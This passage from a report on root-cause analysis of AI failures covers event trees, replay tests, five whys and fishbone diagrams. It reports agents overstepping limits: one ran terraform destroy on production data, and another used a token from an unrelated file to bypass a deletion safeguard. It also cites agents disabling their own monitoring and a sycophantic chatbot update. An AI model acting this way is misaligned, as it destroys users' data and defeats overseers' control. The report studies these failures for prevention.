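| About 10 pm | The platform is back online, with 1,943,200 rows in its table of answers | |

The chart shows gaps in Grigorev's account, which omits the model's version and settings and gives no separate time for the replacement of the state file. The account also puts the restoration exactly 24 hours after the deletion, although the times in its timeline are about 23 hours apart. The agent's saved session and Amazon's records could settle these points.

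In March, Fortune (2026) identified a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss of the database. If the old state file had stayed on the old computer, `terraform destroy` would have deleted only the duplicates, because the state file then in use listed nothing else. The database became vulnerable when the old file came back during an attempt to fix the setup mistake. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable, which fits the chart better.

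### Turning the chart into an event tree

The cancelled `apply` works well as the event tree's starting event because nothing valuable had been lost at that point. Each row below is a branch, where a "yes" ends the sequence and a "no" leads to the next row.

| Branch | Outcome if yes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent finish deleting the duplicates one by one? | Production is untouched | No |
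| Does the state file still list only the duplicates? | `terraform destroy` removes only the duplicates | No |
| Does anybody check the list of resources before the deletion? | Grigorev stops the command | No |
| Does deletion protection save the database? | The site goes down but the data survives | No |
| Does a usable backup exist? | The site is down for about a day | Yes |

If the answer in the last row had been "no", the loss would have been permanent for the older courses. Grigorev had never tested whether the backups could be restored, and was lucky that they could be. The tree also shows that a human check could still have prevented the outage after the agent replaced the state file.

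The tree works well as a record of one accident, but drawing one beforehand is much harder because the agent chooses its own next step. A relief valve either opens or stays shut, while an agent that cannot delete something one way may stop, ask for help or try another method. The first row is there only because Grigorev reported the switch to `terraform destroy`. In the PocketOS case, Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours, so an analyst might well have included a branch for undoing a mistake. But the agent bypassed the dashboard. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent its request straight to Railway's API, which deleted the volume at once.

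An event tree can also understate the risk when an agent gets stuck in a loop. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of 120 agent runs in which repeating the same action was a recurring fault. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of trying something destructive each time a command fails. After 30 failures, the chance that it has done so at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. An event tree with a single branch for "the command fails" would show 2 per cent.

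The attempts are not independent, although even the 45 per cent figure assumes they are. Every failed command stays in the text that the model reads next, and may make a drastic step more or less likely. Early errors persist in the same way. Once the agent's messages described the resources as duplicates, that description was available to every later step, and Grigorev relied on it too. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad deletions when the agent's summary is accurate, but only 40 per cent when it wrongly calls the resources duplicates. In a failure like this one, the reviewer's chance of missing the bad deletion is then 60 per cent, not 10.

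An analyst can reduce these problems by branching on facts about the agent's environment instead of the agent's choices. For example, the answer to "Can this token delete production data?" doesn't depend on what the agent tries. The analyst can also treat a loop as one branch, such as "Does the agent try a destructive command within 30 attempts?", and estimate its probability by running the agent.

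### The replay test

The title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the case for a replay test, in which the investigator runs the alternative instead of imagining it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a recorded step and rebuild the situation at that moment in a safe copy, including the text, files, tools, permissions, model version and settings.
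2. Restart the agent from there many times, and count the bad outcomes.
3. Change only the suspected factor, and do the same again.
4. Compare the two rates.

For the DataTalks.Club case, an investigator could restart the agent in a dummy cloud account from the message in which Grigorev pointed it to the old folder. If the suspected factor were the wording of that message, one set of runs would use the original and the other would add an instruction to leave the current state file alone. A run would count as bad if the agent deleted the dummy production database.

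Suppose that 3 of 20 runs with the original message end badly, which is 15 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 38 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, the probability of three or more bad runs in 20 would be 2.5 per cent, and if it were at the upper end, the probability of three or fewer would be 2.5 per cent. So the agent may fail as rarely as once in 30 runs or more often than once in three.

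Suppose that none of the 20 runs with the extra instruction ends badly. The interval for that set is 0 to 17 per cent, which overlaps the first set's interval. If the instruction made no difference, all three bad runs would still fall in the first set about 12 per cent of the time. If each set had 200 runs and 15 per cent of the first set still ended badly, the first set's interval would narrow to roughly 10 to 21 per cent. With 30 bad runs in the first set and none in the second, there would be little doubt that the instruction made a difference.

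*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents that uses replay to decide what to repair. The system varies the model, the prompt and procedures, and the tools separately, and labels the cause "unknown" when no single cause emerges. Without these steps, developers might train the model to work around a broken tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the test equipment first, because a crashed checker or a missing software package can look like a mistake by the agent.

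Investigators can replay a failure only if they can restore the original conditions. If the provider has withdrawn the model, a test on its successor shows only what the successor does. The systems the agent acts on also change. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and the same command would do far less harm today. An investigator needs a copy of the old behaviour, which few companies keep.

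Replay has limits even with a perfect copy. Restarting at step 40 keeps the first 39 steps fixed, so it cannot show that the trouble began at step 5. Some failures also have no wrong action to replace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses replay to label decisive steps, but when the agent failed by not doing something, it labels the point where the agent gave up instead. Finally, replay measures how a factor changes the failure rate, which is not quite the same as explaining one accident. If 15 per cent of runs fail with the factor and 5 per cent fail without it, about a third of the failures with the factor would probably have happened anyway.

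### How well people and models find the decisive step

Replaying every step of a long log takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tested whether a person or a model can find the decisive step by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that require, for example, searching the web. The decisive step is the earliest one where replacing the action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success.

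Three experts labelled the logs by reading them and, where necessary, visiting the same websites. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they settled those by discussion. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who could be wrong about what would have happened in a rerun.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It named the responsible agent most accurately when shown the whole log at once (53.5 per cent correct), and the exact step most accurately when shown one step at a time (only 14.2 per cent correct). On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero. The methods were more useful across many logs, where all three correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often.

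Newer methods do much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a model first map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then trace the failure through that map. In one log, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another agent misreads it at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. The map helps the model to choose step 16, which is also the experts' answer. These are their results with the model GLM-5.2, alongside those from 2025:

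| Benchmark and method | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, whole log at once, 2026 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, one step at a time, 2026 | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (text), whole log at once, 2026 | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro (text), DeFA, 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Part of the gain since 2025 came from newer models. The step-at-a-time method that scored 14.2 per cent with GPT-4o found the exact step 27.2 per cent of the time with GLM-5.2. DeFA, also using GLM-5.2, nearly doubled that rate. The whole-log method found the exact step less often, but its answer was within three steps of the right one 68.5 per cent of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the logs have ten steps or fewer.

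The higher scores on Who&When Pro call for more caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs were made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This tests whether the labelled error causes the failure, which the original benchmark does not do. But inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Always choosing the last step with written reasoning, whatever it said, would therefore score 99.7 per cent, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8 per cent by reading the logs.

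Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A simple word-counting program that saw only one turn at a time found 65.7 per cent of the inserted errors but 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the inserted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. Investigators deal with natural failures, so the Who&When figure, with the exact step found about half the time, is probably the better guide to what they can expect.

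Benchmarks also differ in which step to look for. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which covers long runs, excludes errors that were later corrected, according to *CoLFA* (2026). In the DataTalks.Club case, the Who&When rule selects the first `terraform apply`, because without it there would have been no duplicates to clean up. Under the LongRCA rule, an investigator could argue that Grigorev corrected that error by cancelling the command, which would make the replacement of the state file the root cause. Both answers are reasonable, and they lead to different repairs.

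At this level of accuracy, a model can usefully suggest which steps to replay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing these suggestions separately from the final attribution, which a person signs. It also warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make the answer reliable.

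## Five whys chains that stop at "the model learned it"

Replay can show an investigator which step of an agent's run went wrong, and a log can show which reply misled a customer. Somebody then asks why the model did it, and many investigations end with the answer. Take the shop's chatbot that gave some customers a false refund deadline. A five whys chain for one of them might run like this:

> A customer could not get a refund for a coat. Why? The customer tried to return it too late. Why? The chatbot had given a deadline of 90 days, but the shop allows 30. Why? The model made an error. Why? It had learned from its training data that shops often allow 90 days.

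The team records the last answer as the root cause and promises to monitor the chatbot more closely. The software advice blog tianpan.co describes an even shorter chain, in which "the model produced an incorrect output" is both the incident and its root cause. This is one practitioner's impression, with no count of how often teams do it.

The last answer in the chain may well be true, but it explains very little. The same model, with the same training, wrote no false deadline in the month's other 99,000 conversations. To explain the failure, the team needs to find what was different this time. Perhaps the customer asked about a gift, or the shop's policy was missing from the prompt. The answer also gives the team nothing to change, because it doesn't identify which training data taught the model about 90 days, or who could have noticed.

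"The model learned it" is a hypothesis that investigators can test. It places the fault in the trained network rather than in the prompt, the documents supplied with it or the computers that run the model.

### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025 shows how much further a chain can go when the developer investigates. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

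OpenAI explained the failure twice in about a week. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a single cause, which fits into a short chain:

> ChatGPT encouraged people's bad ideas. Why? The update had made the model too agreeable. Why? OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

This is better than "the model learned it", because OpenAI decides how to use feedback. But it doesn't explain how a model with such a noticeable fault got through testing and reached a service with 500 million weekly users. The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers both questions.

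During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score each response (for correctness, say, or safety), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new signal sometimes rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal.

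The review side has more links, and the evidence is better because they concern what people did. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and were doing related research. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the other tests looked good and users in a small live trial liked the update. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

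| What went wrong | Change OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Training gave too much weight to short-term feedback | Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction |
| No release test measured sycophancy | Add such tests to the release process |
| The live trial lacked the right measurements | Improve the trials |
| Good test results outweighed the testers' unease | Allow concerns about behaviour to block a release, even without firm numbers |

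A team that followed only the training branch would have arrived at the first row, adjusted the rewards, and sent the next model through the same review with whatever new fault it had. A team that followed only the review branch might have caught the next sycophantic model but kept producing them.

A single chain would also have left out a connection between the branches. The live trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was safe to release.

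### Worse answers from an unchanged model

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's own account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models, though it would have been easy to blame bad training.

The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

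Five whys works rather well on the third bug:

> Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote worse text. Why? The software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. Why? A fast, approximate routine for finding the most likely words sometimes returned wrong results. Why did this only start to matter in late August? Engineers had just removed a workaround that happened to hide the fault. Why? They believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

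Engineers can check every link in this chain by reading or running code. The chain also includes an earlier investigation that stopped too soon. In December 2024, engineers added the workaround for an occasional dropped word. They later thought they had fixed the cause, but it was hiding a deeper one.

One chain would still have found only one of the three bugs. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, listed two on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later described all three. Readers of the postmortem could also extend the chain. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

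The case also shows that random-looking failures and clean test results are poor evidence that the fault lies in the training. With Anthropic's third bug, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, yet the fault was in the code. This undermines the common argument, made on tianpan.co, that five whys breaks down on AI failures because the same prompt may give a different answer next time and nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, as Willison (2025) noted.

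### A stopping rule

A workable rule for investigators is to count an answer as a cause only if somebody could change what it describes and doing so would change the behaviour.

"The model learned it" fails as it stands because it gives the investigator nothing definite to change. "Training rewarded thumbs-ups" could pass. "No release test measured sycophancy" could also pass if the behaviour being explained is the release of a faulty model. The rule only screens out answers that offer nothing definite to change. Several answers can pass for one failure, so the investigator still has to follow the other branches.

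Which changes are possible depends on who is investigating. A shop that rents its model from a developer cannot retrain it, but it can put the refund policy into the prompt, or stop using the model for questions about refunds. In its report, the shop should name the cause it can act on, and it should tell the developer that it suspects a problem with the training.

The one exception to this rule is when two faults are each enough to spoil a reply. Fixing either one alone then changes nothing, so a careless investigator would dismiss both. The remedy is to fix both in the same test and see whether the replies improve.

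Three kinds of evidence can show that a change makes a difference:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | The cause is among the changes between the two versions | Which change it was |
| Altering one part of the input | That part affects the behaviour | Why the model responds to it in that way |
| Retraining without the suspected data or reward | The data or reward helped to produce the behaviour | Whether the same holds for a model of another size or design |

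**Restoring an earlier version** is often the quickest test, and it also stops the harm. OpenAI began restoring the previous GPT-4o on Monday 28 April and needed about 24 hours. If the flattery disappears when the update is removed, the cause cannot be a change in what users were asking. But the rollback removes the new reward signal, the fresher data and every other change together, so it cannot show which of them was responsible. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm without any retraining. A fix that works in one part of the system therefore doesn't prove that the fault began there.

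**Altering one part of the input** gives a more precise answer. In spring 2026, users complained that the programming agent Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop.

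The line had gone out on 16 April alongside a new model, Opus 4.7. The drop also appeared in the older Opus 4.6, which counts against the natural explanation that the new model's training caused it. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

**Retraining** is the most direct test of a claim about training, and usually the most expensive. In the car example, the team suspected that the detector had missed the pedestrian because its training images included few people at dusk. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 200 pedestrians in a fresh set of dusk images, but only 12 of the same 200 after the team retrains it with 5,000 extra dusk images. Any 5,000 extra images might have helped, so the team also trains a version with 5,000 extra daytime images, which misses 28. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the light in the images. Results vary by chance between training runs, so the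 team should train each version more than once. It should also test every retrained detector on the image from the accident.

According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on a language model. They added artificial documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, to the model's training data, and misaligned behaviour increased. A team that had only noticed such documents in the training data could have suspected that they caused the behaviour, but could not have confirmed it.

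The training data that caused a failure may look nothing like it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes models that learned wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, and then misbehaved in many unrelated areas. An investigator who searches the training data for text like the harmful reply could easily miss the cause.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

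The investigation of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins combined several kinds of evidence. Mentions rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5), which gave the investigators a good reason to start with that personality's training.

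There they found a reward signal that, Gizmodo reports, scored responses containing creature words higher than otherwise similar responses without them. This comparison varies little besides the suspected factor, but it tests the reward rather than the model. It shows that training encouraged the habit, but not how much of the habit came from training.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If the investigation had stopped there, the personality would have looked like the root cause. But GPT-5.5 never had that personality and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the faulty reward, and the company thinks a rewarded habit can spread when developers reuse a model's responses as training data. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.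 Investigators could not have derived either change from "the model learned to like goblins".

### When nobody can run the test

Often the evidence is out of reach. The developer may refuse access to the training data, or retraining may cost more than the failure did. The investigator should then record a suspicion as a suspicion:

> The suspected cause, not yet tested, is that the training images included few people at dusk. The evidence so far is that the detector misses 30 of 200 pedestrians at dusk and 6 of 200 by day. Testing this would require retraining the detector with more dusk images and comparing the results, but the supplier will not retrain it.

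Even a large developer with full access to its own models may have to leave the line for the cause empty. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet for two incidents involving its agents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An empty line is more useful than "the model learned it" because it shows that the question is still open.

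People can act on a suspicion before confirming it. McAllister reports that Anthropic could not reproduce its third bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

### Which criticisms get worse

Critics attacked five whys long before anyone applied it to language models. *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, a post by the software engineer John Allspaw on the blog Kitchen Soap, argues that "why" is the wrong question because it leads so easily to "who". In one often-used example, a server failed because an engineer misused part of it, and the engineer misused it because they did not know how to use it properly. Allspaw calls the second answer effectively a tautology. "The model gave a wrong answer because it had learned the wrong thing" is the same kind of answer, but the tautology is harder to spot because a reference to training data sounds technical.

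Allspaw proposes asking people what they noticed, what they expected and what they were trying to achieve at the time. These questions work well on the people around a model, but not on the model itself, because its account of its own reasons is only more generated text. OpenAI's testers, for example, could describe what felt off about the update, and the people who approved the release could explain what they thought the live trial showed.

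Allspaw also holds that investigators construct causes, since they choose where to stop asking. The post quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson on why they stop: the type of event is familiar, the information runs out, the answer is politically acceptable, or they have reached something they can correct. The last reason is half of the stopping rule above, so the rule is open to the same objection, because two teams could disagree about what somebody "could" change. But they would need evidence that the change makes a difference, which Leveson's other reasons for stopping don't require.

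Leveson also cites Rasmussen's suggestion that investigators blame operators so often because it is hard to trace a cause back "through" a human. Tracing one through a neural network is at least as hard, so a learned component is another natural place for a five whys chain to stop. It is also convenient to stop there, because nobody at the review has to take the blame.

The objection that a single chain ignores most of the causes applies about equally with and without a learned component. Card raised it about a hospital. Blumen, an engineer at Salesforce, uses arithmetic to make the same objection in the post *How, Not Why*. If every event has three causes, three whys can end in 27 different places, and five whys can end in 243.

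Defenders of five whys usually say that it is quick and easy to teach, and even Card sees a use for it in the classroom. NHS England and NHS Improvement point out that a team can complete it without statistical analysis. This is an advantage with a broken printer, but it is the method's most serious weakness with a learned component, because the evidence is often a change in a rate. A team can't tell by discussion alone whether a line in a prompt makes an agent 3 per cent worse, or whether the difference between 12 and 28 misses in 200 is more than chance.

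Five whys is still a reasonable way to spend the first half hour, as long as the team treats every answer about training as a guess and runs one chain for why the model behaved as it did and another for why nobody stopped it.

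## Cause categories for fishbone diagrams of machine learning failures

Each five whys chain follows a single line of cause. A fishbone diagram can cover more, because the team has to write something on every rib or decide that there is nothing to write. The rib labels therefore matter a lot, since people tend to look for causes that fit them.

### The manufacturing categories

The usual categories, which come from factories, are people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. If a batch of bolts snaps, the team checks the operator, the press, the heating procedure, the steel, the gauge and the humidity. The list varies, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries, uses machinery, manpower, milieu, methods, management and money. That version omits materials and measurement, the two categories closest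 to training data and testing.

Even the full list fits a learned component badly. For the detector that misses a pedestrian at dusk, the training images could count as materials, but nobody can find them inside the network the way an inspector can cut open a snapped bolt and look at the steel. The training objective, the score that training is meant to improve, could be a method or part of the machine. Testing resembles measurement, but a poor test allowed the faulty detector onto the road rather than causing it to miss anybody.

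The category labels on a fishbone diagram are meant to remind people of causes they have not thought of, but few people who read "materials" will think of thumbs-up ratings. A team that already knows the causes can, with effort, fit them all under these labels. For OpenAI's sycophantic update, the thumbs-up reward could go under methods, the missing sycophancy test under measurement and the overruled testers under people.

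### A working set of eight

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) covers causes in data, models, tools and operating environments, human and organisational processes, adversarial conditions, and governance. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) divides a project into seven phases, from understanding the problem to monitoring the finished model. The categories below draw on both, but deliberately don't include a rib called "model".

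| Rib | What belongs on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | What people decided the system should do, and where | The list of objects a car must recognise omits animals |
| Training data | The examples, their labels and their preparation | Few of the pedestrians in the images are out at dusk |
| Objective and training | What training rewards, and its settings | The score lets a network do well on one common class and badly on the rest |
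| Evaluation | Test data, scoring software and release thresholds | A scoring program marks wrong answers as right |
| Integration and prompts | Instructions, retrieved documents, tools and data formats | A date conversion gives an agent the wrong time |
| Conditions of use | The inputs and surroundings at the time, including attacks | Fog |
| Human use and oversight | How people use, check or overrule outputs | A technician follows an outdated procedure that an assistant presents as current |
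| Monitoring and change control | How people notice problems and manage updates | A supplier replaces the model and nobody repeats the tests |

Evaluation needs its own rib partly because the software that tests models has bugs too. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) sorts problems with such software into ten root causes. Of the problems caused by algorithm errors, 54 per cent arose in scoring outputs or combining the scores. An investigator who trusts the test report could blame training for a fault in the scoring.

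The categories overlap, so a sensible rule is to put each cause where somebody would go to check it. One practitioner quoted in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) discovered after a few months that a filter had excluded a quarter of the team's data. If the model was trained on the remaining data, the filter goes under training data, because the evidence is in the code that prepares the data. The team's failure to notice the problem for months goes under monitoring.

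### Where published categories come from

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, gives carmakers an official list of root cause classes in clause 6.7.2. The classes belong to a causal model of functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses that make a system unsafe even when nothing in it has broken. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, explains that before deployment, engineers can justify a detailed safety requirement by tracing it to a root cause it addresses. After a failure, an investigator could trace the cause back to the requirement that should have covered it.

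ISO's subcommittee on vehicle electronics prepared the document. Experts from 17 countries took part, according to UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells training in the standard. Committees usually settle such lists by discussion, without sampling failures or testing whether two people would classify the same failure the same way. The classes are in the paid document, which makes them awkward to use in a public incident report.

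Researchers have built other lists from actual faults. They often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people agree on 90 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by guessing, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) covers programs that use neural networks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of failures in groups of agents that work together. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines faults in the software around agents.

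| Taxonomy | How the researchers built it | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humbatova and colleagues | Labelled bug reports, code changes and programmers' questions, then interviewed 20 developers | 1,059 documents, of which 149 concerned faults specific to deep learning, plus 226 labels from interviews | No kappa; 10.5 per cent of documents needed a meeting to settle the label |
| MAST | Six experts read logs from five agent frameworks | About 150 logs | Kappa of 0.88 among three annotators, and 0.79 on systems they had not seen before |
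| Shah and colleagues | Two researchers labelled bug reports and fixes in batches of 25, discussing unclear cases after each | 385 faults from 40 software projects | No kappa for the faults |

A high kappa does not necessarily show agreement on what caused a fault. Shah and colleagues report values of 0.83 and 0.86, but these measure agreement on which projects to include and how to sort them. A low number of conflicting labels can also mislead. In the interviews by Humbatova and colleagues, two people gave conflicting labels to only 6 of 297 passages, but in another 196 only one of them saw a fault to label. They fully agreed on the remaining 95.

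MAST has the best agreement of the three, but its categories mostly describe what went wrong in the conversation between agents, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar symptoms can have different root causes. "The agent repeated a step" therefore belongs at the head of a fishbone or in the sequence of events, and the analyst still has to identify its causes on the ribs.

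The categories also depend on the source material. Humbatova and colleagues found no complaints about too little training data in the bug reports and programmers' questions they collected, but 14 in their interviews. Developers can get help with a crash by posting it online, but strangers can't supply them with more training data. The same bias may affect Shah and colleagues' finding that mismatched data formats and changes in other software caused half of the faults, because software projects record these faults when their maintainers can fix them.

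A scheme developed for one kind of system may also not fit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of the failures it describes have no equivalent in MAST, and three of MAST's failures, including lost conversation history, do not occur in that setting.

An organisation can check a borrowed scheme against a small sample of its own failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that random samples of 50 from 3,211 failed runs were enough to find all 17 broad categories and 81 per cent of the 26 detailed ones. Finding 99 per cent of the detailed ones took 2,000 runs. Fifty cases should therefore be enough for choosing ribs, though rare causes will be missing.

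### A pneumonia classifier at a new hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in X-rays. They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

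The study used stored images and no patient was harmed, but the drop is a good head for a fishbone diagram because it is observable and can be stated without assuming a cause. The suspected causes and marks below are an interpretation of the study's evidence.

| Rib | Suspected cause | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task specification | "Pneumonia" means something different in each hospital's labels | Untested | No experiment relabelled the images to one standard |
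| Training data | Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital, so the network learned to recognise the hospital | Supported | Retraining with different rates |
| Objective and training | Training rewarded any clue that predicted the label | Untested | No comparison with another objective |
| Evaluation | The first test used the same two hospitals, so the clue worked there too | Supported | Knowing the hospital is enough for an AUC of 0.861 |
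| Integration and prompts | Indiana's image files differ in format or processing | Untested | No experiment isolated the processing |
| Conditions of use | Indiana's patients or equipment make the task harder | Untested | The data could not separate these factors |
| Human use and oversight | Doctors misused the scores | Ruled out | The AUC came straight from the network's scores |
| Monitoring and change control | Somebody altered the network between the tests | Ruled out | The same trained network produced both results |

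The figure of 0.861 can be approximated from each hospital's image count and pneumonia rate. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's 42,396 images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH's 112,120. So about 92 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, against 20 per cent of those without. Suppose a program ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no information about the lungs. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, it ranks the pneumonia image higher because of the hospital about 73 per cent of the time (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25 per cent or so of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a random ranking is right half the time. The total is roughly 0.86.

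Networks identified the source hospital almost perfectly, for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's. This alone would not prove that the pneumonia network used the difference, but retraining it on sets of images that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital gave stronger evidence. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on those two hospitals' images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The mix of images passes the stopping rule for five whys, because somebody could change it and changing it affects the result.

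The "conditions of use" rib is harder to mark. Networks trained at just one of the two hospitals showed no clear drop in performance on Indiana's images, which is evidence against those images simply being harder to classify. But only about 38 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

In a working hospital, the two ribs that were ruled out could again contain causes, because doctors might ignore correct warnings or a supplier might have updated the network the week before.

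### How a finished fishbone misleads

Without the marks, all eight possible causes would look equally likely. Kalinowski and colleagues add numbers to their fishbones to show how often 188 practitioners mentioned each problem. These numbers are useful for deciding where to look first, but a problem that many people mention may still have had nothing to do with a particular failure.

The diagram also separates causes that do harm only in combination. The uneven pneumonia rates are on one rib and the move to Indiana is on another, but the drop in the network's score required both. At the two original hospitals the shortcut raised the score, and in Indiana a network trained on even rates held up. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) handles part of this problem for a pedestrian detector with a table that links each class of error to a weakness in the model and then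 to its cause. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for hospital reviews of AI failures, records each case as trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. For the X-rays, the trigger would be images from a new hospital and the mechanism would be reliance on clues about the hospital. A team that prefers a fishbone can draw a line between the two ribs and later turn it into an AND gate in a fault tree.

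Pan and colleagues' maintenance assistant, the example in the table of ribs, is an even harder case. The search tool retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current and the technician accepts it. None of the three seems at fault when examined alone, so a team that checks the ribs one at a time could rule them all out.

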